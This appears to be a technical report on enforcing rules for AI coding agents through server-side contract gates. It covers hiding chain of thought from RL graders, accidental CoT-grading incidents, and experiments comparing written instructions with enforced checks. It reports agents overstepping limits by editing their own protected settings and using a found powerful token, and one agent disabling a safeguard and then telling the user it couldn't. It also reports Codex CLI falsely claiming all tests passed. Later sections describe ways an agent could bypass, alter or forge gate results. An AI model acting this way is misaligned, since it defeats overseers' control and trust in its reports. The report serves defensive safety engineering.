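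A stricter rule for records allows new files but blocks any change to existing ones. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of agents' work in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This rule needs few updates, but the archive keeps growing, and the team needs a separate procedure for material it must delete, such as personal data.

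With required fields, the check instead refuses a change that leaves something out. A contract might require every scoring run to save the model's answers, or every change to name the version to restore if it fails. The check can confirm that a field is filled in, but usually not that the content is true. Xia and Wang (2026), in *RESEARCHLOOP*, describe a control system for AI-assisted research that relies heavily on such fields, and they warn that the gates can turn into paperwork if they reward the amount of documentation. In their own project, scripts did the checking, and they estimate that writing the contract for one task took less than five minutes. That estimate covers filling in a template more than deciding what the rules should be.

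Rules that forbid data flows take the most work to maintain. They restrict where information can go, whichever file carries it. For instance, test prompts must not end up in the training data, because the model could memorise the answers. To enforce such a rule, a team must identify the information's source, every place it must not reach, and every route between them. New code can open a new route without changing any protected value.

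### A rule about what graders may see

An important rule of this kind concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained usually writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers, and people and monitoring programs can read this for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If the grader reads the reasoning and gives lower scores to attempts that admit to cheating, the model can raise its score by no longer admitting it.

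The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that automated graders not have access to the model's reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They are recommendations, so they don't show that every grader at OpenAI already works this way.

A contract check could enforce part of this rule. Suppose the team in the example adds reinforcement learning, with a folder of tasks for each training environment. Each folder has a file, `grader.yaml`, that lists what the grader receives:

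```
inputs:
  - task
  - final_answer
```

The contract gets one more rule, and the check gets one more comparison:

```
- {id: grader-inputs, file: environments/*/grader.yaml, field: inputs,
   kind: only, permitted: [task, final_answer, test_results]}

if kind is only and new has an item outside permitted: return REFUSE
```

If an agent adds `transcript` to the inputs, the check blocks the change and reports the item. A list of permitted inputs is safer than a list of banned ones, because the reasoning could appear under many names, such as `messages` or `full_output`. The asterisk makes the rule apply to every environment, including new ones. The team can let agents edit the other files in `environments/`, because the check applies protected rules before free ones.

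This comparison covers only what the file declares. The code that fills in `final_answer` might split the model's output in the wrong place and include the last paragraph of the reasoning. To reduce that risk, the team could use one frozen function to prepare the grader's input for all environments. The project's CI service could then test the function by putting a random string into the reasoning of a sample attempt and searching for it in the exact text the grader receives. Finding the string would show that at least some of the reasoning had reached the grader.

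That test misses reasoning that reaches the grader in altered form, such as a summary. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has proposed a test that could catch this too. It samples attempts, changes only the reasoning, and checks whether the reward changes. Because a language model can give the same answer different scores on different runs, the test has to distinguish the effect of the reasoning from this variation.

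### Accidental breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI

At least two developers have exposed the reasoning to graders by accident. The proposal for the reward test comes from Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. The post draws on Anthropic's published system cards and risk reports to describe three incidents:

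- A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.
- A separate error, which Anthropic had noticed earlier, affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also open to graders, apparently because the company had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.

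A contract gate might have caught the two technical errors, but not the third case, because a team has to adopt a rule before a program can enforce it. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered the errors. It suggests they arose because many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure all of them hid the reasoning, but it labels this an outsider's guess. If that guess is right, a rule that applied to every environment automatically would have addressed the cause.

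Redwood Research argues that someone could have found the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If a fraction q of the inputs contains reasoning, the probability that n random examples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 8% and n = 100, this is 99.98%. For the smaller error, with q at most 0.01%, it is at most about 1%, and a 95% chance of finding one would take about 30,000 examples. These figures apply if the reader knows what to look for and the sample covers all the environments. A representative sample may not exist before the first full training run, so checking each environment as it enters the project has an advantage.

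Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI discovered its own breach by building an automated detector for chain-of-thought grading and running it over past training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A sample of 100 inputs would have included at least one exposed example about 78% of the time, so a single manual review could easily have missed the problem.

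The harm is hard to measure afterwards. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards. Its measure of how well monitors can read the model also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence and said it removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had, but he pointed out that the tests could miss a rare effect. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader had penalised only those attempts, training could have taught it to stop mentioning the goal without changing either result. The public evidence doesn't show that this happened, but the possibility makes prevention more attractive, since a check on the grader's inputs doesn't depend on detecting such a subtle change in the model.

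A contract can require that the reasoning field stays hidden from the grader, but it can't stop habits learned from graded answers from carrying over to the reasoning. Redwood Research's post on Anthropic notes that models don't always separate reasoning sharply from the answer, and sometimes reason in the answer itself, which the grader has to see. One contributor guesses that this carryover, rather than the accidental exposures, is the main reason Anthropic's models seem to write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

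### Two published designs

The example check decides whether an agent may make an edit. ResearchLoop and RegenHarness, two systems described in 2026, combine such permissions with evidence that the work succeeded.

ResearchLoop manages projects in which AI agents run experiments and help write papers. The file `RESEARCH_DIRECTION.md` states the main research question, what result would count against the hypothesis, and how much the agents may do on their own. Agents can read this file, but only people may change it. Each task has its own contract, which lists the research question the task serves, the files the agent may edit, the results it should produce, and the claims it may not make. Agents may add evidence files but may not rewrite or delete old ones. In the first three versions of the project, people made every change to the direction file, which is consistent with the rule but doesn't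 show whether an agent ever tried to break it.

ResearchLoop's main gate checks each claim before it can appear in the paper as a result. A program compares the project with a list of required evidence, checking that files exist, that they contain certain text or that their hashes match. For example, the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported statements needs a record of controlled runs, a fixed baseline and a file of audit labels. Early versions of the project lacked this evidence, so the claim stayed out of the paper. Xia and Wang later included it, but only for results from their automated audit. The three checks for this claim test only whether a file exists, so an empty file of audit labels would pass. People still decide what a claim may cover and approve its use in the paper.

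RegenHarness comes from robotics. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, describe a harness for robots that carry out long tasks, such as inspecting a warehouse. After a mission, the system can propose changes to the harness, for example to how it chooses between robot skills or recovers from a failure. Each proposal comes with a manifest that names the affected component, the mission records that prompted the change, the intended effect and the version to restore if it fails. Write Hⱼ for the current harness, H̃ⱼ for the proposed one and Rⱼ for a fixed set of test cases. The rule for the next version is

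Hⱼ₊₁ = H̃ⱼ if A(H̃ⱼ, Hⱼ, Rⱼ) = 1, and Hⱼ₊₁ = Hⱼ otherwise.

A equals 1 only if the proposal meets four conditions:

1. It preserves the existing rules on safety and evidence.
2. It does no worse than the current harness on designated tests.
3. It improves a measure that the team chose in advance.
4. It has authorisation for release.

The first condition acts as a contract check. The system that proposes changes is not allowed to weaken A itself, the gate that decides when the robot has completed a step, or the lower-level safety controls. Planning components can add restrictions but can't remove those set by a lower safety layer. The test cases in the second condition include out-of-date sensor data, repeated requests and interrupted runs.

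The third condition makes RegenHarness much more selective than the example contract. RegenHarness would reject an edit that only tidies the configuration because it improves nothing, whereas the example check allows any edit to `train.py`. ResearchLoop falls between the two. It would let an agent change a learning rate if the task's contract listed the file, but a claim that the new rate reduces harmful answers would need its own evidence. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes another system that tests changes to a harness before adopting them, using both the tasks that prompted a change and tasks hidden from the component that proposed it. The system also logs which parts changed and whether it accepted the changes.

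RegenHarness also controls when an accepted change takes effect. A robot finishes its current mission with the version it started with, and if a release fails, the harness returns to the last accepted version. This is a strong safeguard for software, but Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has already damaged. A bad change that the gate misses therefore does more harm in a robot than in software alone.

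The evidence for ResearchLoop is mixed. Xia and Wang gave the system 16 analysis tasks and ran each three times with one language model. The share of unsupported claims was 8.4 percentage points lower than with an ordinary prompt, a reduction of 63%. When they removed only the evidence gate, the share rose by 5.4 points. With so few tasks, the difference from the ordinary prompt fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.081). The audit also counted a claim as supported if it referred to a file, table, metric or computation in the workspace. Agents in the system are already instructed to do something close to this, so better scores don't necessarily mean more accurate claims. An earlier experiment with 225 runs found no effect from the gate, and the researchers describe it as a properly powered negative result. In a separate coding test, the full system solved 24 of 50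 steps, compared with 7 for ordinary prompting, but the test doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

No results yet show whether RegenHarness's four conditions select good changes. Wang, Jie and colleagues test the harness during missions by demonstrating a four-legged robot inspecting a warehouse and completing a circuit. They also propose testing revisions by comparing a frozen harness with an accepted revision on new tasks, with the same model and robot skills, but they don't report running that comparison.

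## Written instructions compared with enforced checks

A contract takes work to write and maintain, and it can cause false blocks, in which the gate refuses a harmless change. If agents nearly always obeyed a sentence in the rules file, the contract would add little benefit.

### The case for instructions

*From prompt rules to failing tests* provides some of the best evidence that written instructions work. In it, the engineer Gillen describes a few hundred sessions with coding agents, using five models from two vendors, with and without automated checks. Current models followed stated rules well, although Gillen had expected the agents to forget written rules under pressure unless a failing check enforced them. Gillen now recommends starting with a clear sentence in the instructions.

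*rules and gates* (2026), a practitioner's post about prompting, recommends turning each rule into a condition that the agent can test before it moves on. An agent can easily answer yes to "Did I verify this?" without having verified anything, but "Do I have URLs?" is harder to answer wrongly. The post calls these conditions gates and credits them with large reductions in misbehaviour. In this report they still count as instructions, because the agent itself decides whether each condition is met.

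Xu and Wu, whose results Dhuri (2026) summarises in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave two coding agents instruction files that no longer matched the project's code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices. One added sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The experiment also shows that obeying instructions can be risky. One of the agents, Codex CLI, rewrote working code to match the old file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

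The agent in *GenAI-based development platform*, by contrast, often doesn't follow its checklist, although it hasn't tried to bypass the commit hook. A checklist with many steps is harder to follow than a single rule about the code, which may explain part of the difference from Gillen's result. The choice of model probably explains some of it too. In Gillen's sessions, an instruction file that worked with a current model failed almost every time with the previous generation, and the two vendors' models responded differently. A team that relies on instructions therefore has to retest them whenever it changes models.

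Breaches are also hard to notice. Sessions that broke Gillen's rules still passed every functional test and ended with summaries that reported no problems. Gillen separates *adherence*, which is the model following its instructions, from *conformance*, which is the code meeting the rule regardless of who wrote the code. Without a check, a team doesn't know how often its code conforms.

Even a high compliance rate may be too low for some rules. If each change has a 99% chance of complying with a rule, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in 100 changes is about 63%. That hardly matters for a formatting rule, because someone can fix the formatting later. But in the example project, one unnoticed increase in the harm limit would apply to every later training run.

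### Agents that can edit their own settings

The most direct comparison of instructions with enforcement uses Dispach, the agent tool whose "floor" rejects changes to six protected settings. Hossain and Mahmud, in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, began with an incident in which a user asked an agent to create a file in the home directory, where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the home directory to its list of writable locations and then created the file.

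To measure how often this happens, they wrote twelve requests that could lead an agent to change a protected setting. Six direct requests named the change, and six indirect requests described only an outcome, such as reaching the agent's programming interface from a laptop on the same wifi. The shortest way to do that is to change `server.host`, the setting that controls which machines can connect to the agent. Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings. Six further requests asked for legitimate changes that should succeed.

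GPT-5.6 Luna received each request six times under most conditions. The table shows how many times the model tried to write a protected value and how many times the value ended up in the configuration file.

| Protection | Indirect, attempted | Indirect, saved | Direct, attempted | Direct, saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 8 | 17 of 36 | 17 |
| Prompt listing the forbidden fields | 10 of 36 | 10 | 0 of 36 | 0 |
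| Prompt describing the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 0 | 19 of 36 | 19 |
| Both prompts together | 3 of 18 | 3 | 1 of 18 | 1 |
| Floor | 3 of 36 | 0 | 23 of 36 | 0 |

With no protection, the model saved a protected value on 25 of the 72 requests, or 35%. On the wifi request, it did so in five of six passes. In each indirect case, it did what the user had literally asked for rather than pursuing a plan of its own.

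Each prohibition worked only on requests that used its vocabulary. A prompt that listed field names stopped the direct requests, which used those names, but didn't help with the indirect ones. In all six passes, the model responded to an indirect request mentioning a secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and keys, by changing a field that the prohibition listed by name. A prompt that described effects, such as making the agent reachable from other machines, stopped the indirect requests but didn't help with the direct ones. Combining the two prompts reduced the saved changes to 4 of 36, compared with 12 of 36 without protection in the same run.

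Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compares the prohibition with the wording of the request, not with the effect of its own action. The floor avoids this problem because it checks the field the agent is about to write, however the user phrased the request. Across two versions of the tool and two models, the agents attempted a protected write in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. In a small pilot with similar results, two newer Claude models saved protected values in 13 of 22 cases without the floor and in none of 24 with it, although they tried in 15 of those 24.

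The floor didn't noticeably obstruct legitimate changes. The larger model completed 22 of 35 with the floor and 21 of 36 without it. But none of those requests tried to tighten a protected setting. For five of the six settings, the floor rejects any new value because the tool can't always distinguish a stricter value from a looser one. An owner who wants a stricter setting has to edit the file by hand.

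The 35% rate depends heavily on the permission in the requests. In preliminary runs without it, the model changed nothing, because the tool's description told it never to change settings on its own initiative. The study also has only six wordings of each type, and passes of the same request tend to give similar results, so the effective sample is closer to six than to 36. A fault in Dispach placed the user's message after the agent's first actions in later calls to the model, which could have affected some counts. The floor covers only writes through the configuration tool, so an agent with a command shell could bypass it by editing the file directly.

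### Why attempts belong beside outcomes

An experiment on a safeguard can record zero breaches because the safeguard stopped them or because nobody tried. The probability of a breach is the product of two quantities:

P(breach) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

Instructions reduce the probability that an agent attempts a prohibited change, and gates reduce the probability that an attempt succeeds. In the Dispach data, agents attempted a protected write in 39% of cases with the floor, and the larger model did so in 35% without protection. The floor made almost no difference to how often agents attempted these writes, but it reduced the probability of success to zero.

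Hossain and Mahmud also describe a test in which a count of zero harmful writes is not evidence that the gate works. The test, which comes with Dispach, has the agent read six web pages designed to provoke harmful writes. In three runs on two models, none of the pages led to one. But the agents never attempted a harmful write, so the gate never had to block one, and a broken gate would have scored the same.

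Counting attempts doesn't by itself show that a gate covers every route. If the 65 attempts had been independent random trials, zero successes would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 4.5%. But the floor is deterministic, so repeating a few writes many times reveals little about whether it would block a different one.

To cover more routes, the researchers tried seventeen variations directly through the tool, such as unusual capitalisation and protected fields inside larger blocks of settings. The floor rejected five, and the tool rejected four more as unknown settings. The tool saved the other eight, but none loosened a limit. The researchers also wrote requests designed to find gaps. Agents attempted a protected write in response in 33 of 98 cases, and none of these writes succeeded.

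Hossain and Mahmud identified attempts from the arguments of the agent's tool calls and outcomes from the saved file. The agent's own account was less reliable. In one case, it turned off a safeguard and then told the user that it couldn't do so. Before running any model, the researchers confirmed that each protected setting could be changed with the floor off. Otherwise, a technical obstacle might have been mistaken for restraint by the model or evidence that the floor worked.

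For a contract gate, the equivalent record is a log of refused changes. Three months without a refusal could mean that agents are following the rules or that someone has disconnected the check. The team can find out which by occasionally submitting a change that breaks a rule, such as one that raises the harm limit from 2% to 3%, and confirming that the gate blocks it.

### One rules file and four coding agents

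The Dispach experiment tested short prohibitions, while Dhuri tested the kind of general rules file that many teams put in their projects. The file was 278 words long and covered topics such as handling money, storing passwords and querying databases. Dhuri gave it to four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment began.

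The agents worked on small web applications, each with three successive tasks and a set of tests that the agents couldn't see. The three conditions were no file, the rules file, and a neutral file of similar length without specific rules. Claude Code completed 20 applications under each condition, and the other agents completed about 12. This table gives the average percentage of hidden tests passed at the end.

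| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Codex CLI | 99.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| OpenCode | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 |

One line in the file caused the drop for Codex CLI. It required any operation that a client might retry, such as a payment, to be *idempotent*, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. The client sends a unique key so that the program can recognise a repeat. Codex CLI applied this rule even when the task didn't mention keys. The hidden tests sent no key, so the program rejected their requests.

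The agent's interpretation was defensible because the file recommended the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, although it also contained an instruction to implement exactly what each task asked. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Its own tests had passed because it had written them for the requirement it had added.

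This result shows that agents can interpret the same sentence differently, but a gate wouldn't necessarily have done better. If the team had turned the strict reading into a check, the gate would have required a key from all four agents and blocked correct code. With a check, though, the team can read the exact condition and test it on examples before relying on it. The size of the drop is uncertain because Dhuri ran each combination once, the drop came from six of Codex CLI's twelve applications, and mistakes in earlier tasks carried over into later ones.

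The experiment couldn't show whether the file's rules prevent the mistakes that the automated checkers looked for, because the agents made none of those mistakes even without the file. The checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across the finished applications, and all were false alarms.

A separate part of the study looked at security boundaries. Three of the agents faced four situations:

- A permitted web address refused a request, while an older address marked "do not use" would have worked.
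- The agent's access token had expired, but the project contained a more powerful token and instructions for a destructive command.
- Text that the agent read during its task told it to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended installing an invented software package that the task didn't need.

In the first three situations, the agent worked with a simulated web service over HTTP, the protocol web programs use to exchange requests. Dhuri's gate was a filter in front of that service that blocked and logged listed requests. The filter is a runtime control rather than a contract gate, but it allows a similar comparison between a written rule and an enforced one. The rules file contained an extra rule for each boundary, and Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts.

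Attempts to cross a boundary occurred in only 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all five, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

An error in the experiment script removed the comparison Dhuri most wanted. The plan was to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but at the three HTTP boundaries the script ran them only with the gate. The study therefore can't show whether the rules file changes how often agents cross those boundaries when there is no gate. The logged attempts are only a partial substitute, because an agent may behave differently after being blocked, and the difference between three attempts and two is too small to interpret.

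Only the neutral-file condition ran without the gate. In that condition, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused it in three of those. The invented package involved no HTTP requests and had no gate. An agent added it in one of the 15 runs with the neutral file and in none of the 30 runs with the rules file or no file.

One result favours the rules file over the gate. OpenCode used the powerful token it found in the project in all five runs without a file and in four with the neutral file. The rules file prohibited using any credential that the agent hadn't been given for the task. With that file, the token reached the service in none of the five runs, although the gate had to block one attempt to use an administrator's token. The gate was also active in the runs without a file, but its list covered only the destructive command, so it let other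 requests with the found token through. Five runs are too few to establish the effect, but they illustrate how a general instruction can cover cases that a gate's list omits.

### Turning written rules into checks

A team that already has a rules file can generate some of its checks from that file. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that does this in three stages.

The tool first divides the file into separate rules and keeps the headings that each one appears under. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend, the part of the software that runs on the server. A language model then combines the headings and the text into a rule that makes sense on its own.

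Another step then sorts the rules by the evidence needed to check them. Rules about commands, such as a ban on a certain build command, need a check when the agent runs the command. Rules about code style need an analysis of the code's structure. Rules about which parts of a program may use which others need a map of the program's dependencies. For each of these, a coding agent writes a small Python program and tests it on samples. Developers can read, edit or disable the programs before using them.

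Finally, the tool runs the checks while the agent works. To check commands, it places a substitute program where the shell will find it before the real one. If an agent runs `npm`, for example, the substitute examines the arguments and either blocks the command with an explanation or passes it on. Other checks examine the edited code and report the broken rule, the file and usually the line, so that the agent can correct its work. For rules that require judgement, such as not using another component's stored data without a proper interface, a language model reviews the code and can only issue warnings.

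The tool interprets vague rules strictly. For example, given the rule "Use pnpm" (a package installer), it blocks three alternatives throughout the project. Sharma accepts the false blocks this causes because developers can correct them by making the rule more precise.

Sharma compared three arrangements on 300 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The first gave the agent only the rules file, the second added a language model that criticised the agent's changes, and the third used ContextCov. The agent had up to five rounds of feedback in the second and third arrangements.

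| Arrangement | Changes with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rules file and model critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures favour ContextCov partly because they were scored with its own checks, and only its agent had received feedback from those checks. When the model critic judged the final changes instead, it found no fault in 30.1% of ContextCov's changes and 29.2% of those made with only the rules file, which is practically no difference. The critic may have been assessing other things, but the result still depends heavily on how the changes are judged.

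The 50.3% figure needs particular caution because Sharma reports identical results for the critic's group under both scoring methods, with 151 clean changes out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations. Two independent measures could coincide like this, but one set of results may instead be a duplicate of the other. The comparison with the rules file alone is safer.

The generated checks also make mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with about 83% of a sample of 384 violations the checks found in existing code, so roughly one in six was a false alarm. The projects had no rules files for this purpose, so a model created them from the developers' documentation and settings, and the resulting rules may not match what the developers wanted.

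The benchmark's own tests measured the improvement in solved tasks, so it doesn't depend on ContextCov's scoring. Agents solved 13 more tasks with ContextCov than with the rules file alone (p = 0.031), but the difference would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for Sharma's three comparisons. The experiment gives no sign that the checks prevented agents from solving tasks, though they raised the average time from 328 to 422 seconds.

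### What to write down and what to enforce

These experiments support using instructions for most rules and gates for the smaller number of rules where a single breach would matter. None of them tested a gate on a project that trains an AI model, where an agent may be able to raise its score by breaking a rule, so the low rate of attempts in Dhuri's study may not hold there.

Instructions are better suited to rules that require judgement. "Prefer simple code" and "ask before making a large change" are useful, but a program can't reliably decide whether a diff follows them. Instructions can also prevent wasted work. If an agent in the example project hasn't been told not to edit `score.py`, it might spend hours training and evaluating several models with a modified scorer before the contract gate rejects the change.

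A short rules file is cheap to use. In Dhuri's study, it added about 3 cents to the 78 cents it cost to have Claude Code work on an application, and a neutral file added about the same. Longer files cost more because the agent processes every line on every request, even when most of the rules are irrelevant to the task.

A gate is better when a program can recognise a violation and the team can't accept relying on the agent to follow a written instruction. The limits and scoring code in the example project meet both conditions. The gate applies equally to a new model, an agent from another vendor and a developer who has never read the rules file.

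For such rules, it makes sense to use both. The instruction reduces the number of attempted violations, and the gate blocks the rest. Gillen adds a repair loop, which sends the agent the reason for a refusal and lets it try again within a fixed budget. Without this loop, a person has to read the failed check and pass the problem back to the agent.

Gillen suggests putting a rule in the written instructions first, then adding a check if the boundary is important. Once a check exists, the team can remove a rarely needed rule from the instructions to keep the file short. If the check then keeps rejecting changes for the same reason, the team should put the rule back. In Gillen's tests, the rules that agents broke were usually unwritten, and a failing check often revealed the omission.

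## Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

A gate offers more protection than a written instruction only if the agent can't bypass it, alter it or fake its result. Security engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a malicious user might already have a legitimate account, so keeping outsiders off the machine wouldn't be enough.

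The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A contract gate is a reference monitor for one kind of action, changing the approved version of a project. A coding agent is much like Anderson's user because it has legitimate access and can run programs. Even an agent that is only trying to finish its task can find the same gaps a malicious user would, as one did in the settings experiment when it gave itself write access to the home directory.

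Anderson's example of a failure is the GCOS III operating system. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system did certain work on the program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the check would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. The same applies to any bot or account that a team exempts from a contract gate.

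### Local hooks and server-side checks

A hook on the agent's machine fails the first condition. According to Git's documentation, a developer can skip the pre-commit hook with a single option, and Git doesn't copy local hooks when someone clones a project. The documentation recommends enforcing policies on the server instead. A *pre-receive* hook runs there whenever someone pushes commits, and if it fails, the server rejects the whole push. The agent can still change anything in its own copy, which isn't the approved version.

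Hooks inside an agent's tools can miss edits even when nobody is trying to evade the hooks. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes a hook he wrote to keep an agent's edits within two source folders. He attached it to a tool named `write_file`, but the agent made its edits with another tool, `apply_diff`, so the hook never ran. The edits were harmless and the test passed, and Eisele discovered the gap only when he looked at the tool calls. He then extended the hook to four editing tools, but it still didn't cover shell commands.

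A longer list of tools can't close that last gap. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a command before it runs, but can't observe or control the process the command starts. In the example project, the agent is allowed to edit `train.py` and has to run it. It could add a line that rewrites `limits.yaml`, and a hook on the editing tools would detect only the permitted edit to `train.py`. A check on the server compares the files themselves, so it finds the new limit whichever program wrote it.

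NVIDIA recommends operating-system controls, which cover every process in the agent's sandbox no matter how the process starts. These are useful alongside a gate because they can prevent the agent from running experiments with an altered scorer before it submits anything. Local hooks are also worth keeping because they can report a violation before the agent builds more work on it.

The gate also has to run before the change takes effect. *CI Safety*, a set of rules for coding agents published by the developer jbaruch, allows some text edits to go straight to the main branch, but only if a gate keeps all other files out of those pushes. The gate has to be on the server unless the hosting service can't provide one, and a CI check that runs after the push doesn't count.

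GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes two suitable mechanisms. A team can make the contract check a required status check, which must pass before anyone can merge. On some plans, GitHub can also reject any push to a private project that changes a listed file. Adding `eval/score.py` to that list takes one line, but the rule can't distinguish a lower harm limit from a higher one.

Both mechanisms allow exemptions. In an example from GitHub (2023), one set of rules requires pull requests and forbids deleting the main branch, with no exemptions. A second set requires status checks to pass but exempts a chosen bot. If that bot were a coding agent, it could merge changes that fail the contract check. A team that uses this arrangement should put the contract check in the set without exemptions.

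### Protecting the contract, the program and the verdict

The example check reads the contract from the base commit, so an agent can't remove protection from `limits.yaml` and raise the harm limit in the same pull request. GitHub follows the same principle for code owners, the people whose approval a team can require for changes to particular files. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the list of owners must be on the base branch of the pull request.

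The program that performs the check needs the same protection. If the CI service runs the version of that program in the proposed change, the agent can replace it with one that always passes. The team can run the check from the base commit instead, or keep it in a separate project that the agent can't write to. Extra CODEOWNERS's *Checks and evaluation reference* describes a GitHub tool that lets approved bots stand in for code owners on some files. By default, a bot's approval doesn't count for the tool's own policy file, the lists of code owners or the files that define CI jobs.

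An agent could also forge a passing result without changing the program. On GitHub, any account with write permission can set the result of any status check, and an agent often has that permission to push its work. To prevent this, the team can specify which app must report the result, and GitHub then blocks the merge if the result comes from any other source.

The gate stays out of the agent's reach only if it has its own credentials and the agent can't obtain them. A CI job that runs tests shouldn't hold these credentials, because the tests run the agent's proposed code, which could read them. The contract check only reads files, so it can run in a separate job.

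The agent's account also shouldn't have permission to edit the repository's rules. Those rules are GitHub settings, so switching off the required check wouldn't appear in any diff. An agent that works under a developer's account has all of that developer's permissions. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent repeatedly used a powerful token it found in the project, so an agent may use any spare permissions it has.

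The evidence a gate relies on should also be out of the agent's reach. Extra CODEOWNERS can require a certain label on a pull request before a bot's approval counts. Its documentation warns that a bot with permission to approve can also change the labels, so they aren't independent evidence. A contract gate that accepted a label such as "safety-reviewed" would have the same weakness if the agent could add that label.

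A genuine pass can also appear on the wrong change. GitHub attaches check results to a commit, not to a pull request, but a contract verdict depends on the base branch as well as the proposed version. If an experimental branch already has a 3% limit, a commit that keeps it at 3% passes. The agent could then open a second pull request to merge the same commit into the main branch, where the limit is 2%. Until the check runs again, the second pull request could show the earlier pass. Extra CODEOWNERS, now at version 0.1, withholds a pass when two open pull requests share a commit, but it can't stop one opened later from briefly showing the earlier result. According to its documentation, this gap still rules out production use.

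Finally, a gate needs a safe response to missing information. Extra CODEOWNERS rejects any pull request with 3,000 or more changed files, because GitHub lists only the first 3,000 and the list may be incomplete. Otherwise, a change to `limits.yaml` could get through unchecked in a large enough pull request. The tool also reports a failure when someone disables its policy, because GitHub counts a "neutral" result on a required check as a pass.

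### Testing the gate

The example check is only 26 lines long, which helps with Anderson's third condition. But it depends on Git, on the program that reads the contract file and on the settings that connect it to the merge button. A mistake in any of these can disable the gate without producing an error. SSW's *Team as code owners* describes one such mistake on GitHub. If someone puts a team's name alone on a line of the code owners file, GitHub treats the name as a file path with no owners. The line then matches nothing, and the pull request shows no warning.

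A gate therefore needs its own tests, and most of them should be deliberate violations. A check that always returned ALLOW would pass every test made of legitimate changes. For the example project, the tests could include these:

| Test | Expected result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the harm limit from 2% to 3% | REFUSE | The number comparison is missing or reversed |
| Replace the 2 with the word "low" | REFUSE | The check allows values it can't read |
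| Rewrite the contract to free `limits.yaml`, and raise the limit | REFUSE | The check reads the proposed contract |
| Rename `score.py` | REFUSE, naming `scoring-code` | The check looks only at new paths |
| Replace a hard prompt with a second copy of an easy one | REFUSE | The check only counts prompts |
| Report a pass from another account | Merge stays blocked | The gate accepts results from any source |
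| Change the learning rate | ALLOW | The check refuses everything |

The rename test has to examine the reason as well as the verdict, because a check that missed the old path would still return REFUSE for the new one. The last test matters because a gate can also fail by blocking legitimate work. When Eisele extended his hook to `apply_diff`, it blocked an edit to a permitted file because the tool call's details weren't where the hook looked for them.

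The team can also test the tests by deliberately breaking the check. If someone deletes line 21, which compares numbers, at least one test should fail. If none does, the tests wouldn't detect the same mistake in a real edit to the check.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that the gate is secure. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups that tested computer systems by trying to break into them. Every team known at the time had succeeded, but even if one had failed, the system's security would have been unknown, because the result depended on the team's skill.

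### Changing the contract itself

A contract sometimes has to change, for example when the team adds a second scoring file or decides that agents may edit the code that loads training data. Because the check reads the contract from the base commit, it applies the old contract's rules to any proposed replacement. The contract therefore needs a rule for changes to `contract.yaml` itself.

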